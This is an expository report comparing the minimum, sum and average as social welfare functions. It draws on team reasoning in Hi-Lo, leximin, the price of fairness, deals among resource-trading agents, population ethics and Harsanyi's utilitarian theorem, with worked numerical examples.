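# Choosing a social welfare function for a group of agents: minimum, sum and average, and when each preserves zero utility

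## What does it mean for a group of agents to have a utility?

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the utilities of a group's members into a single number. This number measures how good an outcome is for the members together, much as an individual's utility measures how good it is for that individual. The best-known rules use the minimum, sum or average of the members' utilities. Economists and philosophers use such rules to judge policies and divisions of goods, and game theorists use them to work out what a team should do. The rules can rank the same options differently, so members who agree to do what is best for the group may still not know which option to choose.

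### Agents, actions and groups

The group is a finite set $N$ of agents, each of whom picks one action from a finite list. An action profile consists of one action for each agent and determines the outcome. For example, two agents with three actions each have nine possible profiles. Each agent $i$ has an individual utility function $u_i$, which assigns a number $u_i(a)$ to every profile $a$, and $u_i(a) > u_i(b)$ means $a$ is better for $i$ than $b$.

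What "better" means depends on the problem. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden interpret the numbers as a measure of what a player wants to achieve. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin's interpretation depends on the context. If a group is deciding where to build a facility, an agent's utility can be minus the distance from their home to the site. If people are sharing fruit to get a certain vitamin, it can be how much of the vitamin each person absorbs.

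A group is any non-empty set $G$ of agents, so two agents make three groups (each agent alone, and the pair). A group utility function $u_G$ assigns a number to every action profile, which includes the actions of agents outside $G$ because they can help or hurt the members. The utility of a group of one is that agent's own utility, $u_{\{i\}} = u_i$. This convention lets us ask how a group's utility relates to the utilities of its subgroups, including single agents.

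So far, a group's utility need not depend on its members' utilities. One could give a football team a utility equal to the goals it scores, whatever the players feel. A social welfare function makes $u_G(a)$ depend only on the members' utilities at $a$. This is a substantive assumption, which economists call welfarism. If each member's utility is the same at two profiles, the group's utility must be the same too, even if one profile came about by fair agreement and the other by bullying. Moulin, who works within this approach, calls it reductionist and compares the agent in it to a machine that produces welfare.

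### Three formulas

Write $|G|$ for the number of members of $G$. The three rules are then:

$$\text{Rawlsian minimum:}\quad u_G(a) = \min_{i \in G} u_i(a)$$

$$\text{Sum:}\quad u_G(a) = \sum_{i \in G} u_i(a)$$

$$\text{Average:}\quad u_G(a) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} u_i(a)$$

The minimum is named after the philosopher John Rawls, and choosing the profile with the highest minimum is called maximin. The literature on dividing goods uses other names for these rules. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) calls the sum "utilitarian" and the minimum "egalitarian" social welfare.

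One of Endriss's allocations shows how the formulas work on groups of different sizes. It divides four goods among three agents, whose utilities are then 10, 28 and 25. For all three agents, the minimum is 10, the sum 63 and the average 21. For the second and third agents alone, the minimum is 25, the sum 53 and the average 26.5. Adding the first agent to that pair therefore raises the sum but lowers the minimum and the average. Adding the third agent to the first two raises the sum from 38 to 63 and the average from 19 to 21, and leaves the minimum at 10. In general, a new member can never raise the minimum, and can never lower the sum if nobody's utility is negative. The average rises if the new member's utility is above it and falls if it is below.

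The sum and the average always rank profiles in the same order when the group's membership is fixed, because the average is then the sum divided by a constant. Endriss gives this as the reason someone who cares about average utility may find the sum attractive. The two rankings can differ only when comparing groups of different sizes.

All of this assumes that utilities are comparable and never negative. Utilities are comparable if a 5 for one agent and a 5 for another stand for the same amount of whatever utility measures. Without some such assumption, it is unclear what adding the two numbers, or picking the smaller, would mean. Moulin finds comparability easy to accept for distances and vitamins and hard to accept for a taste for cake or art. If utilities are never negative, zero is the worst any agent can do. Zero is the lowest feasible level in most of Moulin's examples, but distances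 with a minus sign in front are a natural measure that breaks this condition. This report keeps both assumptions for now.

The term "social welfare function" also has an older, narrower meaning in the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. His function takes in only each person's ranking of the alternatives, with no information about how strong the preferences are or how they compare between people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The minimum, the sum and the average take in numbers. Amartya Sen brought this richer input into Arrow's framework, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers it separately, under welfare aggregation.

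### Why cooperation seems to call for a group utility

Ordinary game theory assigns utilities to individual players, not to groups. A rational player chooses the action with the highest expected utility for himself or herself, given a belief about what the others will do. The central solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a profile of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing action alone. Players may be selfish or generous, and their utilities will reflect this, but a generous player's utility is still that player's own.

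A simple game called Hi-Lo has raised the most doubt about whether this is enough. Thomas Schelling introduced the game, and Michael Bacharach later named it. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Hi they get 5 each, if both choose Lo they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing.

| | $j$ plays Hi | $j$ plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **$i$ plays Hi** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
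| **$i$ plays Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are both Nash equilibria, even though it seems obvious that both players should play Hi. A player who expects the other to play Lo gets 1 by playing Lo and 0 by playing Hi. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, mention a third equilibrium in which both players randomise. With the payoffs above, each would play Hi with probability 1/6 and have an expected payoff of 5/6, which is worse for both than (Lo, Lo).

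Suppose that $i$ tries to reason her way to Hi. Hi is her best choice if she has grounds to expect Hi from $j$. But $j$ is in the same position, and has grounds to play Hi only if he can expect it from her. To know what he will do, $i$ must already know what she will do, which is what she is trying to work out. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) calls this a vicious circle. A shared expectation of Hi would confirm itself, but this doesn't give $i$ grounds to choose Hi because, as Gold and Sugden observe, a shared expectation of Lo would also confirm itself. Yet in experiments virtually all players choose Hi.

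One could try to patch the theory by having $i$, who has no idea what $j$ will do, treat $j$'s two actions as equally likely. Hi then has an expected utility of 2.5 and Lo of 0.5. Gold and Colman object that $j$ can reason too. If the argument is sound, $j$ can foresee that $i$ will follow it and play Hi. His best reply is then to play Hi for certain, which contradicts the even odds the argument started from. This objection assumes that the players are perfectly rational and that each knows the other is. A less than perfectly rational player will choose Hi if he thinks the other will play Hi with any probability above 1/6, and Gold and Sugden grant that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict Hi. But they find it unsatisfactory to explain success in so transparent a game by flaws in the players' reasoning.

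Another fix is to add an axiom. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone whenever there is one. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but it stipulates that answer without explaining it, and Gold and Colman report that Harsanyi and Selten considered the axiom a stopgap.

Making the players care about each other does not help either. Gold and Colman define each player's utility as $\lambda$ times their own payoff plus $1-\lambda$ times the other's, where $\lambda = 1$ is complete egoism and $\lambda = 0$ is complete altruism. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell of Hi-Lo, so this utility equals the original payoff for every $\lambda$, and the equilibria stay the same.

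Theories of team reasoning start from a different question. A player who asks "What should I do?" gets stuck, whereas "What should we do?" has a plain answer, and each player can then do his or her part in it. Gold and Sugden set this out as a pattern of inference with explicit premises:

1. We are the members of a certain group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, that is, thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
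3. Each of us wants a certain function $U$ to be as large as possible.
4. One action profile, and only one, makes $U$ as large as possible.

So each of us should do our part in that profile. If the group has only one member, the pattern reduces to ordinary individual reasoning, with $U$ as that person's own utility, which matches the convention $u_{\{i\}} = u_i$. If two profiles tie for the highest value of $U$, premise 4 fails and the conclusion does not follow.

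The third premise introduces group utility. Team reasoners need something to maximise, which Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, call a "collective payoff". For Hi-Lo, Gold and Sugden interpret $U$ as the pair's welfare and set it equal to the players' common payoff. The minimum, sum or average would work equally well. For (Hi, Hi), these are 5, 10 and 5; for (Lo, Lo), they are 1, 2 and 1; and when the players' choices differ, all three are 0.

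A group utility is only part of the solution, though. Karpus and Gold point out that replacing each player's payoffs in Hi-Lo with numbers that express the team's ranking of the outcomes leaves the game's structure unchanged. Two players who each reason individually about how to maximise the *group's* utility still have to guess what the other will do. The second premise solves this problem, because a team reasoner compares whole profiles and does not have to predict the partner's action. So Hi-Lo supports a new kind of reasoning, and it supports group utility because that reasoning requires one. It does not follow that $U$ must be a function of the members' utilities, and what teams in fact aim at is disputed.

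### When the members' utilities differ

To choose between the minimum, the sum and the average, we need a game in which the two players can get different utilities, unlike Hi-Lo, where they always get the same. In one such game, agent $i$ chooses between three actions, "give", "share" and "keep", and agent $j$ has only one action, so $i$'s choice determines the outcome. If $i$ gives, $i$ gets 0 and $j$ gets 10. If $i$ shares, $i$ gets 3 and $j$ gets 4. If $i$ keeps, $i$ gets 5 and $j$ gets 0.

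| Action of $i$ | Utility of $i$ | Utility of $j$ | Minimum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Share | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Keep | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Here ordinary game theory has a definite answer, because agent $i$ has nobody's behaviour to predict and does best by keeping. The puzzle of Hi-Lo does not arise, but we can still ask which action would be best for the pair. "Give" is best by the sum and the average, and "share" is best by the minimum. The sum ranks the three actions in the reverse order of $i$'s own utility.

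Pareto efficiency doesn't settle the matter either. A profile is Pareto efficient if no other available profile is better for someone and worse for nobody. As Endriss notes, this test requires no comparison between one agent's utility and another's, which makes it easy to accept, but many options often pass it. In this game they all do, because any change that helps $i$ hurts $j$ and vice versa. Choosing the best action for the pair requires either weighing a gain to one agent against a loss to the other or deciding whose position counts, and each formula does this differently.

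The rules also differ in whether one agent's zero utility makes the group's utility zero. If $i$ gives, $i$'s utility is zero, and the pair's utility is zero under the minimum but 10 under the sum. A game is zero-preserving if zero utility for any subgroup implies zero utility for every group that contains it. This game is zero-preserving when the group's utility is the minimum, but not when it is the sum or the average.

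## Where do the minimum, the sum and the average disagree?

The sum and the average always give the same ranking when the groups being compared are the same size, even if their members differ, as with two different teams of five. Only the minimum can then disagree with them. With size fixed, a profile whose sum is 10 per cent lower also has an average that is 10 per cent lower. "The sum" can therefore stand for both rules until the size of the group changes.

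### What each rule gives up

Suppose ten agents have a utility of 10 each, and a change gives nine of them 12 and the tenth 0. The sum rises from 100 to 108 and the minimum falls from 10 to 0, so the change is an improvement by the sum but not by the minimum. The sum counts a unit of utility the same whoever has it, so a loss of any size to one member is worthwhile if the others together gain more. In a large group, the others may hardly notice their gain. If one member of a group of 1,001 loses 10, the sum still rises if each of the others gains slightly more than 0.01.

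If nine agents rise from 10 to 100 and the tenth falls from 10 to 9.9, the sum rises from 100 to 909.9. The minimum falls, so maximin ranks the new profile lower, and no gain to the nine could make up for the tenth agent's loss of 0.1. If the tenth agent stays at 10 while the nine rise to 100, the minimum is 10 in both profiles and maximin treats them as equally good, even though nine agents are better off and nobody is worse off. A group that chooses by maximin can therefore end up with a profile that isn't Pareto efficient.

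Both problems occur in practice. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) discusses the scheduling of US flights, where delays cost the airlines an estimated 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut the total cost dramatically, but most went unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) considers a disaster that brings down the power grid. Sending repair crews to the cities first reconnects more households sooner, but may leave rural areas without power for a very long time. The paper also gives a medical example of the opposite problem, in which expensive treatment for a few gravely ill patients may use up money that would have spared thousands of people a less serious disease.

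### Leximin

The minimum depends only on the lowest utility in a profile. A standard fix is leximin, which sorts the utilities in each profile from lowest to highest and compares the two lists position by position. The better profile has the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ. If the worst-off members are equally well off, leximin compares the second worst-off, and so on.

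*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with three agents and two indivisible goods, $r_1$ and $r_2$. An agent who gets nothing has utility 0.

| | $r_1$ only | $r_2$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

With two goods and three agents, at least one agent gets nothing, so the minimum is always 0 and maximin ranks every division equally. The sum is highest when agent 2 gets both goods, which gives the sorted utility list (0, 0, 17). If agent 1 gets $r_1$ and agent 2 gets $r_2$, the list is (0, 2, 5), which ranks higher under leximin because its second entry is 2 rather than 0. The best division under leximin gives $r_1$ to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 3, and its list is (0, 5, 6). Its sum is 11, compared with the maximum of 17.

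A profile that is best by leximin is always Pareto efficient, because a change that helps someone and hurts nobody raises the sorted list of utilities at the first place where it differs. But like the minimum, leximin lets a tiny loss to the worst-off agent outweigh any gain to the others, so it still ranks nine agents at 100 and one at 9.9 below all ten at 10. It also applies this rule further up the list. When two profiles tie on the worst-off agent, a tiny loss to the second worst-off outweighs any gain to those above.

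Leximin ranks profiles but gives no formula for $u_G$. A group can imitate it with a weighted sum that puts by far the heaviest weight on the lowest utility, but Chen and Hooker report that the weights differ so much in size that the computation becomes unstable. A group that wants a number, for example to check whether its utility is zero, can use the minimum and break ties with leximin.

Chen and Hooker want to give the worst-off priority, but not when this takes too much utility from others. One compromise is to maximise $(1-\lambda)$ times the sum plus $\lambda$ times the minimum. In the game where agent $i$ can give, share or keep, with utilities (0, 10), (3, 4) and (5, 0), "share" scores higher than "give" when $\lambda$ is above 1/2. Chen and Hooker object that nobody can tell what a given $\lambda$ means in practice. They start instead from a rule that Hooker and Williams proposed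 in 2012. It scores two agents by the sum of their utilities if those utilities are at least $\Delta$ apart, and otherwise by twice the lower utility plus $\Delta$.

The parameter $\Delta$ is an amount of utility, and anyone within $\Delta$ of the worst-off agent also counts as disadvantaged. With $\Delta = 0$ the rule is the sum, and with a large enough $\Delta$ it is the minimum. In the same game, "share" wins when $\Delta$ is above 4. With three or more agents, the rule counts everyone within $\Delta$ of the bottom as if they were at the bottom. If $\Delta = 3$, the profile (0, 2, 5) scores 8 and (0, 3, 4) scores 7, so moving one unit from the best-off agent to the middle one lowers the score. Chen and Hooker therefore replace the minimum with leximin, maximizing the lowest utility first and then the next lowest, until they reach agents who are no longer disadvantaged. This makes the utilities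 of all the disadvantaged agents matter, although some transfers from a better-off to a worse-off agent can still lower the score.

### The price of fairness

How much of the sum does a group lose by looking after its worst-off members? Bertsimas and colleagues call the proportion lost the price of fairness:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{highest possible sum}-\text{sum under the fair choice}}{\text{highest possible sum}}$$

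Their "max-min fair" choice is leximin applied to rescaled utilities, with each agent's utility measured as a fraction of the most that agent could get. They assume that utilities are never negative and that the set of achievable utility lists is compact and convex. Convexity means that any mixture of two achievable lists is also achievable, for instance because the group can divide its resources finely or draw lots. If all agents also have the same maximum, the price is at most

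$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

This is 11.1 per cent for two agents, 25 per cent for three, 36 per cent for four and 44.4 per cent for five, and it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

In outline, the proof sets every agent's maximum at 1 and lets $\phi$ be the highest level that all $n$ agents can reach together. The list $(\phi,\dots,\phi)$ is on the boundary of the convex set of achievable lists, so there are non-negative weights $\gamma_j$, adding up to 1, such that $\sum\gamma_j u_j\le\phi$ for every achievable list. Each agent can reach 1 in some list, so no weight is larger than $\phi$. For any achievable list with sum $S$, the inequality gives $\sum\gamma_j(1-u_j)\ge 1-\phi$. Because no weight exceeds $\phi$, this means $\phi(n-S)\ge 1-\phi$, so $S$ is at most $n+1-1/\phi$. Leximin gives every agent at least $\phi$, for a total of at least $n\phi$. The ratio of $n\phi$ to $n+1-1/\phi$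 is smallest when $\phi=2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

The loss can be this large in a communications network. Suppose three links, each with a capacity of 1, are connected in a row. Three short connections each use a different link, two long connections use all three links, and each connection's utility is its transmission rate. The sum is highest when the short connections get 1 each and the long ones get nothing, for a total of 3. Leximin gives all five connections 1/3, for a total of 5/3, which is 44.4 per cent less.

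The rescaling matters when agents have different maximum utilities. Suppose the short connections get 10 units of utility per unit of transmission, and the long ones still get 1. The highest sum is now 30. The rescaled rule still gives every connection a rate of 1/3, so the total is about 10.7 and the loss 64 per cent. Without rescaling, the plain Rawlsian minimum would give all five connections a utility of 10/21, for a total of about 2.4 and a loss of 92 per cent. The published bounds are therefore of little use for the plain minimum unless the maxima are equal.

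Whether a group may rescale utilities so that every agent has the same maximum depends on what the utilities represent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) accepts rescaling when utilities only represent each agent's preferences. It rejects rescaling when they have a meaning of their own, such as years of healthy life after a kidney transplant, minutes of flight delay or money. It also gives exact bounds for the rescaled rule when maxima differ, and finds that the price of fairness is highest when one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

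Convexity matters even more. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two agents who can either give everything to one of them, for utilities of 1 and 0, or split the resources and get $\varepsilon$ each. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, maximising the minimum selects the split, which reduces the sum by 98 per cent. If the agents can toss a coin for all the resources, each has an expected utility of 1/2 and the loss disappears, although one of them still ends up with nothing.

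Indivisible goods often create this kind of problem. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studies agents with additive utilities who each value the whole collection of goods at 1. For two agents, the highest possible sum can be 3/2 times the highest sum among allocations that maximise the minimum. Maximin can therefore lose one third of the sum, compared with at most 11.1 per cent in the convex case. For larger groups, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the number of agents.

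They also consider the worst of the divisions that maximise the minimum. With three or more agents, the loss from that division has no limit. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 care only about one good and agent 3 cares only about another. Either agent 1 or agent 2 must go without, so the minimum is 0 for every division. Every division therefore maximises the minimum, even the one that gives each good to someone who has no use for it. Leximin rules out that division, and its worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

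Maximising the sum, however, can reduce the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) proves this with two agents and three goods. In one version of the example, agent 1 values the goods at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Giving each good to the agent who values it more produces the highest sum, but leaves agent 1 with 1 and agent 2 with 0.02. If agent 2 gets the second good as well, the utilities are 0.5 and 0.51. Maximising the sum therefore raises it by only 0.01 while cutting the minimum from 0.5 to 0.02, and changing the numbers can make this contrast as extreme as one likes.

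The asymmetry arises because the sum is at least $n$ times the minimum, so a high minimum guarantees a high sum, but one member can still have low utility when the sum is high. This alone is not an argument for maximin, because a large drop in the minimum may affect only one member out of thousands.

### Which exchanges lead to the best sum, and which to the best minimum?

These comparisons assume that somebody picks the outcome for the whole group. Endriss and colleagues instead let the agents, which they think of as software programs, trade indivisible goods with one another. The agents start with some division of the goods and make deals until no acceptable deal remains, so the outcome depends on which deals they will accept.

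Suppose first that the agents can pay each other, and that each accepts a deal only if it comes out ahead after payment. Endriss and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist exactly when the deal raises the sum of utilities. If every agent comes out ahead, the sum must have risen, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if a deal raises the sum by $D$, let each of the $n$ agents pay its own gain minus $D/n$, where a negative payment means that the agent receives money. The payments add up to zero and every agent ends up $D/n$ better off.

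Any sequence of such deals therefore eventually reaches the highest possible sum. Each deal raises the sum and there are only finitely many divisions of the goods, so trading must end, and another deal is always possible while the sum can still rise. For example, if agent 1 owns a good worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2, a sale at 5.5 leaves both 1.5 better off.

The deals may have to involve several goods at once. In another of their examples, agent 1 owns two goods, worth 2 and 3 separately and 7 together, and agent 2 values either good at 3 and the pair at 8. Selling one good would lower agent 1's utility by at least 4 and raise agent 2's by only 3, so the agents have to trade both goods together. If the utilities of separate goods add up, trading one good at a time is enough.

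Without money, selfish agents can fail to reach the highest sum. Agent 1 will not give away the good it values at 4, even though agent 2 values it at 7. If agents accept every deal that helps someone and hurts nobody, they are sure to reach a Pareto efficient division, but not necessarily one with the highest sum. They do reach the highest sum when each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent and an agent's utility is the sum of the values of its goods, because agents then give the goods they have no use for to agents who value them.

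The agents need a different criterion for accepting deals if they are to reach the highest minimum. Endriss and colleagues call a deal equitable if it raises the lowest utility among the agents taking part. Any sequence of equitable deals ends with the group's minimum as high as possible. A deal between two well-off agents can be equitable without changing the group's minimum, so the minimum alone is not enough to prove that trading stops. The proof therefore uses leximin. Every equitable deal is an improvement by leximin, so the agents can never return to an earlier division. And if a higher minimum is still available, the deal that leads to it is equitable.

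Raising the minimum can increase inequality. In one example, two agents have utilities of 3 and 7, and swapping their goods gives them 12 and 5. The swap is equitable because the lowest utility rises from 3 to 5, but the gap between the agents grows from 4 to 7.

Selfish agents can reach the highest sum of utilities, but only under demanding conditions. They must be able to afford every payment and find every possible deal, and they must not spoil good deals by understating how much they want them. Reaching the highest minimum requires agents who know how well off their partners are and are willing to lose out for them.

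Endriss and colleagues leave money out when they measure welfare. If we counted it, and members could freely pay one another in money worth one unit of utility per unit to everyone, the sum and the minimum would no longer conflict. The group could choose the profile with the highest sum $S$ and use payments to give each member $S/n$. No other profile could have a higher minimum, because the minimum never exceeds the average, which is at most $S/n$. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, $i$ could give and $j$ could then pay $i$ 5, which leaves both with 5, while sharing gives them only 3 and 4.

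### When members join, leave or merge

The sum and the average part ways once the size of the group can change. Let $G$ and $H$ be groups with no members in common, and write $S$, $A$ and $M$ for a group's sum, average and minimum. When the groups merge,

$$S_{G\cup H}=S_G+S_H,\qquad A_{G\cup H}=\frac{|G|A_G+|H|A_H}{|G|+|H|},\qquad M_{G\cup H}=\min(M_G,M_H).$$

Admitting one person is the same as merging with a group of one. If the newcomer has utility $v$ and nobody else is affected, the sum changes by $v$ and the average by $(v-A_G)/(|G|+1)$. The minimum falls to $v$ if $v$ is below it, and otherwise stays the same.

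The formulas also show how far one can judge a whole group by its parts. If the sum for $G$ rises and utilities in $H$ stay the same, the merged sum rises by the same amount. A rise in the minimum of $G$ may leave the merged minimum unchanged. For example, if someone in $H$ has 5, raising the lowest utility in $G$ from 10 to 12 does not affect the merged minimum. Averages can mislead when people move between groups. Suppose $G$ has two members, with 30 and 20, and $H$ has one member, with 10. If the member with 20 moves to $H$, the average of $G$ rises from 25 to 30 and the average of $H$ rises from 10 to 15, although nobody's utility has changed. The sums change from 50 and 10 to 30 and 30, so their total remains 60.

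Suppose four partners, each with a utility of 10, are deciding whom to admit. Pat would have a utility of 6 as a partner and would not affect the others. Quinn would have 14, but one of the current partners would drop to 9.

| Admit | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Pat | 46 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Quinn | 53 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Both | 59 | 9.8 | 6 |

The partners should admit both candidates under the sum, only Quinn under the average, and nobody under the minimum. But these figures leave out how the candidates fare if the partners turn them down. Suppose each would then have a utility of 0. If we count all six people in every row, the sums stay the same and the averages rank the rows in the same order as the sums. The minimum becomes 0 in every row except the last, where it is 6. All three rules then rank admitting both highest, so the disagreement came from counting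 Pat and Quinn only if they joined.

### Total and average in population ethics

Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will ever live. Counting the same people in every option is much harder there, because someone who is never born has no utility to enter in the table. Utility in this field usually measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, and zero marks a neutral life, so utilities can now be negative.

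The view that the best population is the one with the highest sum leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2013) quotes his formulation, in which any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life is worse than some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. If the ten billion have a utility of 100 each, slightly more than a thousand billion people with 1 each have a higher sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the problem to the idea that a large enough gain in the quantity of life can make up for any loss in its quality.

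The average avoids this conclusion, but it can favour adding a person whose life is worse than neutral, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. If two people have utilities of −100 each, adding a third with −40 raises the average to −80, although the sum falls from −200 to −240. The average also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom that life doesn't affect. A child with a utility of 60 raises the average if everyone else who has ever lived averages 50, but lowers it if they average 70, so the case for having the child could depend on how well people lived in antiquity.

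Blackorby and colleagues describe the difference in terms of a critical level, the utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. For the sum this level is zero, and for the average it is the current average. They also consider rules with a fixed critical level $\alpha$, which maximise

$$\sum_{i}(u_i-\alpha).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the sum. Blackorby and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above zero, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living then lower the total. But adding someone with a modestly good life also makes the outcome worse. If $\alpha$ is 5, ten new people with 4 each lower the total by 10, and one new person with −4 lowers it by only 9, so the rule ranks adding the one bad life above adding the ten worth living.

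Blackorby and colleagues note that, even outside utilitarian rules, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with the principle that adding a life above neutrality makes the world better if nobody else is affected. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, keep the sum and accept the conclusion.

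## What are the arguments for the sum and for the minimum?

Examples cannot settle the choice between the rules, because each rule sometimes gives an answer that is hard to accept. Economists and philosophers have therefore tried to derive the sum or the minimum from general principles. Most of their arguments assume a fixed group, so an argument for the sum is also an argument for the average.

### Harsanyi's theorem

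John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the sum in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The argument concerns groups that choose between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Almost any practical choice is between lotteries, because nobody can be sure how things will turn out.

An agent maximises expected utility if it ranks lotteries by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves this way if its preferences meet four conditions. The first three are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, and that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly. The fourth, independence, matters most here. It requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery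 into two others doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The proof also provides a way to measure utility. If the agent's worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, an outcome has utility 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

Harsanyi makes three assumptions:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $u_i$.
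2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, $u_G$.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that there are constants $c$ and $w_i$ such that, for every action profile $a$,

$$u_G(a)=c+\sum_{i\in G}w_i\,u_i(a).$$

None of the assumptions mentions adding up the members' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Suppose the group consists of Ann and Bob. Write $(x,y)$ for an outcome in which Ann's utility is $x$ and Bob's is $y$, and set $u_G(0,0)=0$. Now compare two coin tosses. One leads to $(x,y)$ on heads and $(0,0)$ on tails, and the other leads to $(x,0)$ on heads and $(0,y)$ on tails. With either coin Ann has an even chance of $x$ and otherwise gets 0, and Bob has an even chance of $y$ and otherwise gets 0. Both are indifferent,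 so the group must be too:

$$\tfrac12u_G(x,y)+\tfrac12u_G(0,0)=\tfrac12u_G(x,0)+\tfrac12u_G(0,y).$$

Hence $u_G(x,y)=u_G(x,0)+u_G(0,y)$. The other half of the proof shows that $u_G(x,0)$ is proportional to $x$. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, Ann is indifferent between getting $x$ for certain and getting 1 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, he is indifferent too, so $u_G(x,0)=x\,u_G(1,0)$. The same reasoning works for Bob, so the group's utility is $w_Ax+w_By$, with $w_A=u_G(1,0)$ and $w_B=u_G(0,1)$.

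This version assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof that works for any finite set of outcomes. If $u_G$ were not a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities, then, by linear algebra, we could shift probability between outcomes in a way that changes the group's expected utility but no member's. The group would then prefer one of two lotteries that all its members find equally good, which contradicts the third assumption.

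That assumption does not guarantee positive weights. As Hänni points out, a group that maximised *minus* the sum of its members' utilities would also satisfy it. To get positive weights, we can strengthen the assumption to a Pareto condition for lotteries, which says that the group prefers one lottery to another if some members do and no member has the opposite preference. Hänni also doubts that every group should satisfy the third assumption, because some groups may have preferences that they do not hold on their members' behalf.

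The theorem constrains the group's choice even when the weights aren't fixed. In the game where agent $i$ can give, share or keep, the utilities of $i$ and $j$ are (0, 10), (3, 4) and (5, 0). If $i$ keeps with probability 0.6 and gives with probability 0.4, the expected utilities are 3 and 4, the same as if $i$ shares, so the group must be indifferent between sharing and this lottery. But an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a lottery above the better of its two outcomes. Whatever the weights, "share" therefore can't be better than both alternatives, although it is the only choice that maximin recommends. With a weight of 1 for $j$, the group should give if the weight for $i$ is below 2 and keep if it is above 2, and all three actions tie if it is exactly 2.

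### What the theorem leaves open

The plain sum gives everyone the same weight, but the theorem also allows weights of 1 and 1,000. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't fix the unit of each person's utility, so we can double Ann's utilities and halve her weight without changing any of the group's preferences. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only if the members' utilities already have a common unit.

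Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close part of this gap with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If we can compare levels of well-being between people, this principle and Harsanyi's assumptions together imply that the group can use one utility function for everyone and add up the utilities with equal weights.

Harsanyi's assumptions don't settle how this utility function relates to well-being. Suppose a person with well-being $w$ has von Neumann–Morgenstern utility $\sqrt w$. Two people with well-being 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if one has 10 and the other 0, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. A group that adds up these utilities gives more weight to gains at lower levels of well-being, which philosophers call prioritarianism. This satisfies all of Harsanyi's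 assumptions, but it isn't utilitarianism if utilitarianism means maximising the sum of well-being.

Amartya Sen objected over several years that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries and so may not measure welfare. One of the papers in which he made this objection, *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), also derives leximin from axioms. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with money. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing to 500 dollars for certain. If her utilities for nothing, 500 and 1,000 dollars are 0, 0.4 and 1, the step from 500 to 1,000 looks bigger than the step from nothing to 500. But we could also score every lottery by the square root of its expected utility. This would rank all lotteries in the same order, but the three certain amounts would score 0, 0.63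 and 1, making the first step look bigger. We cannot tell from her choices between lotteries which score measures how much the money matters to her.

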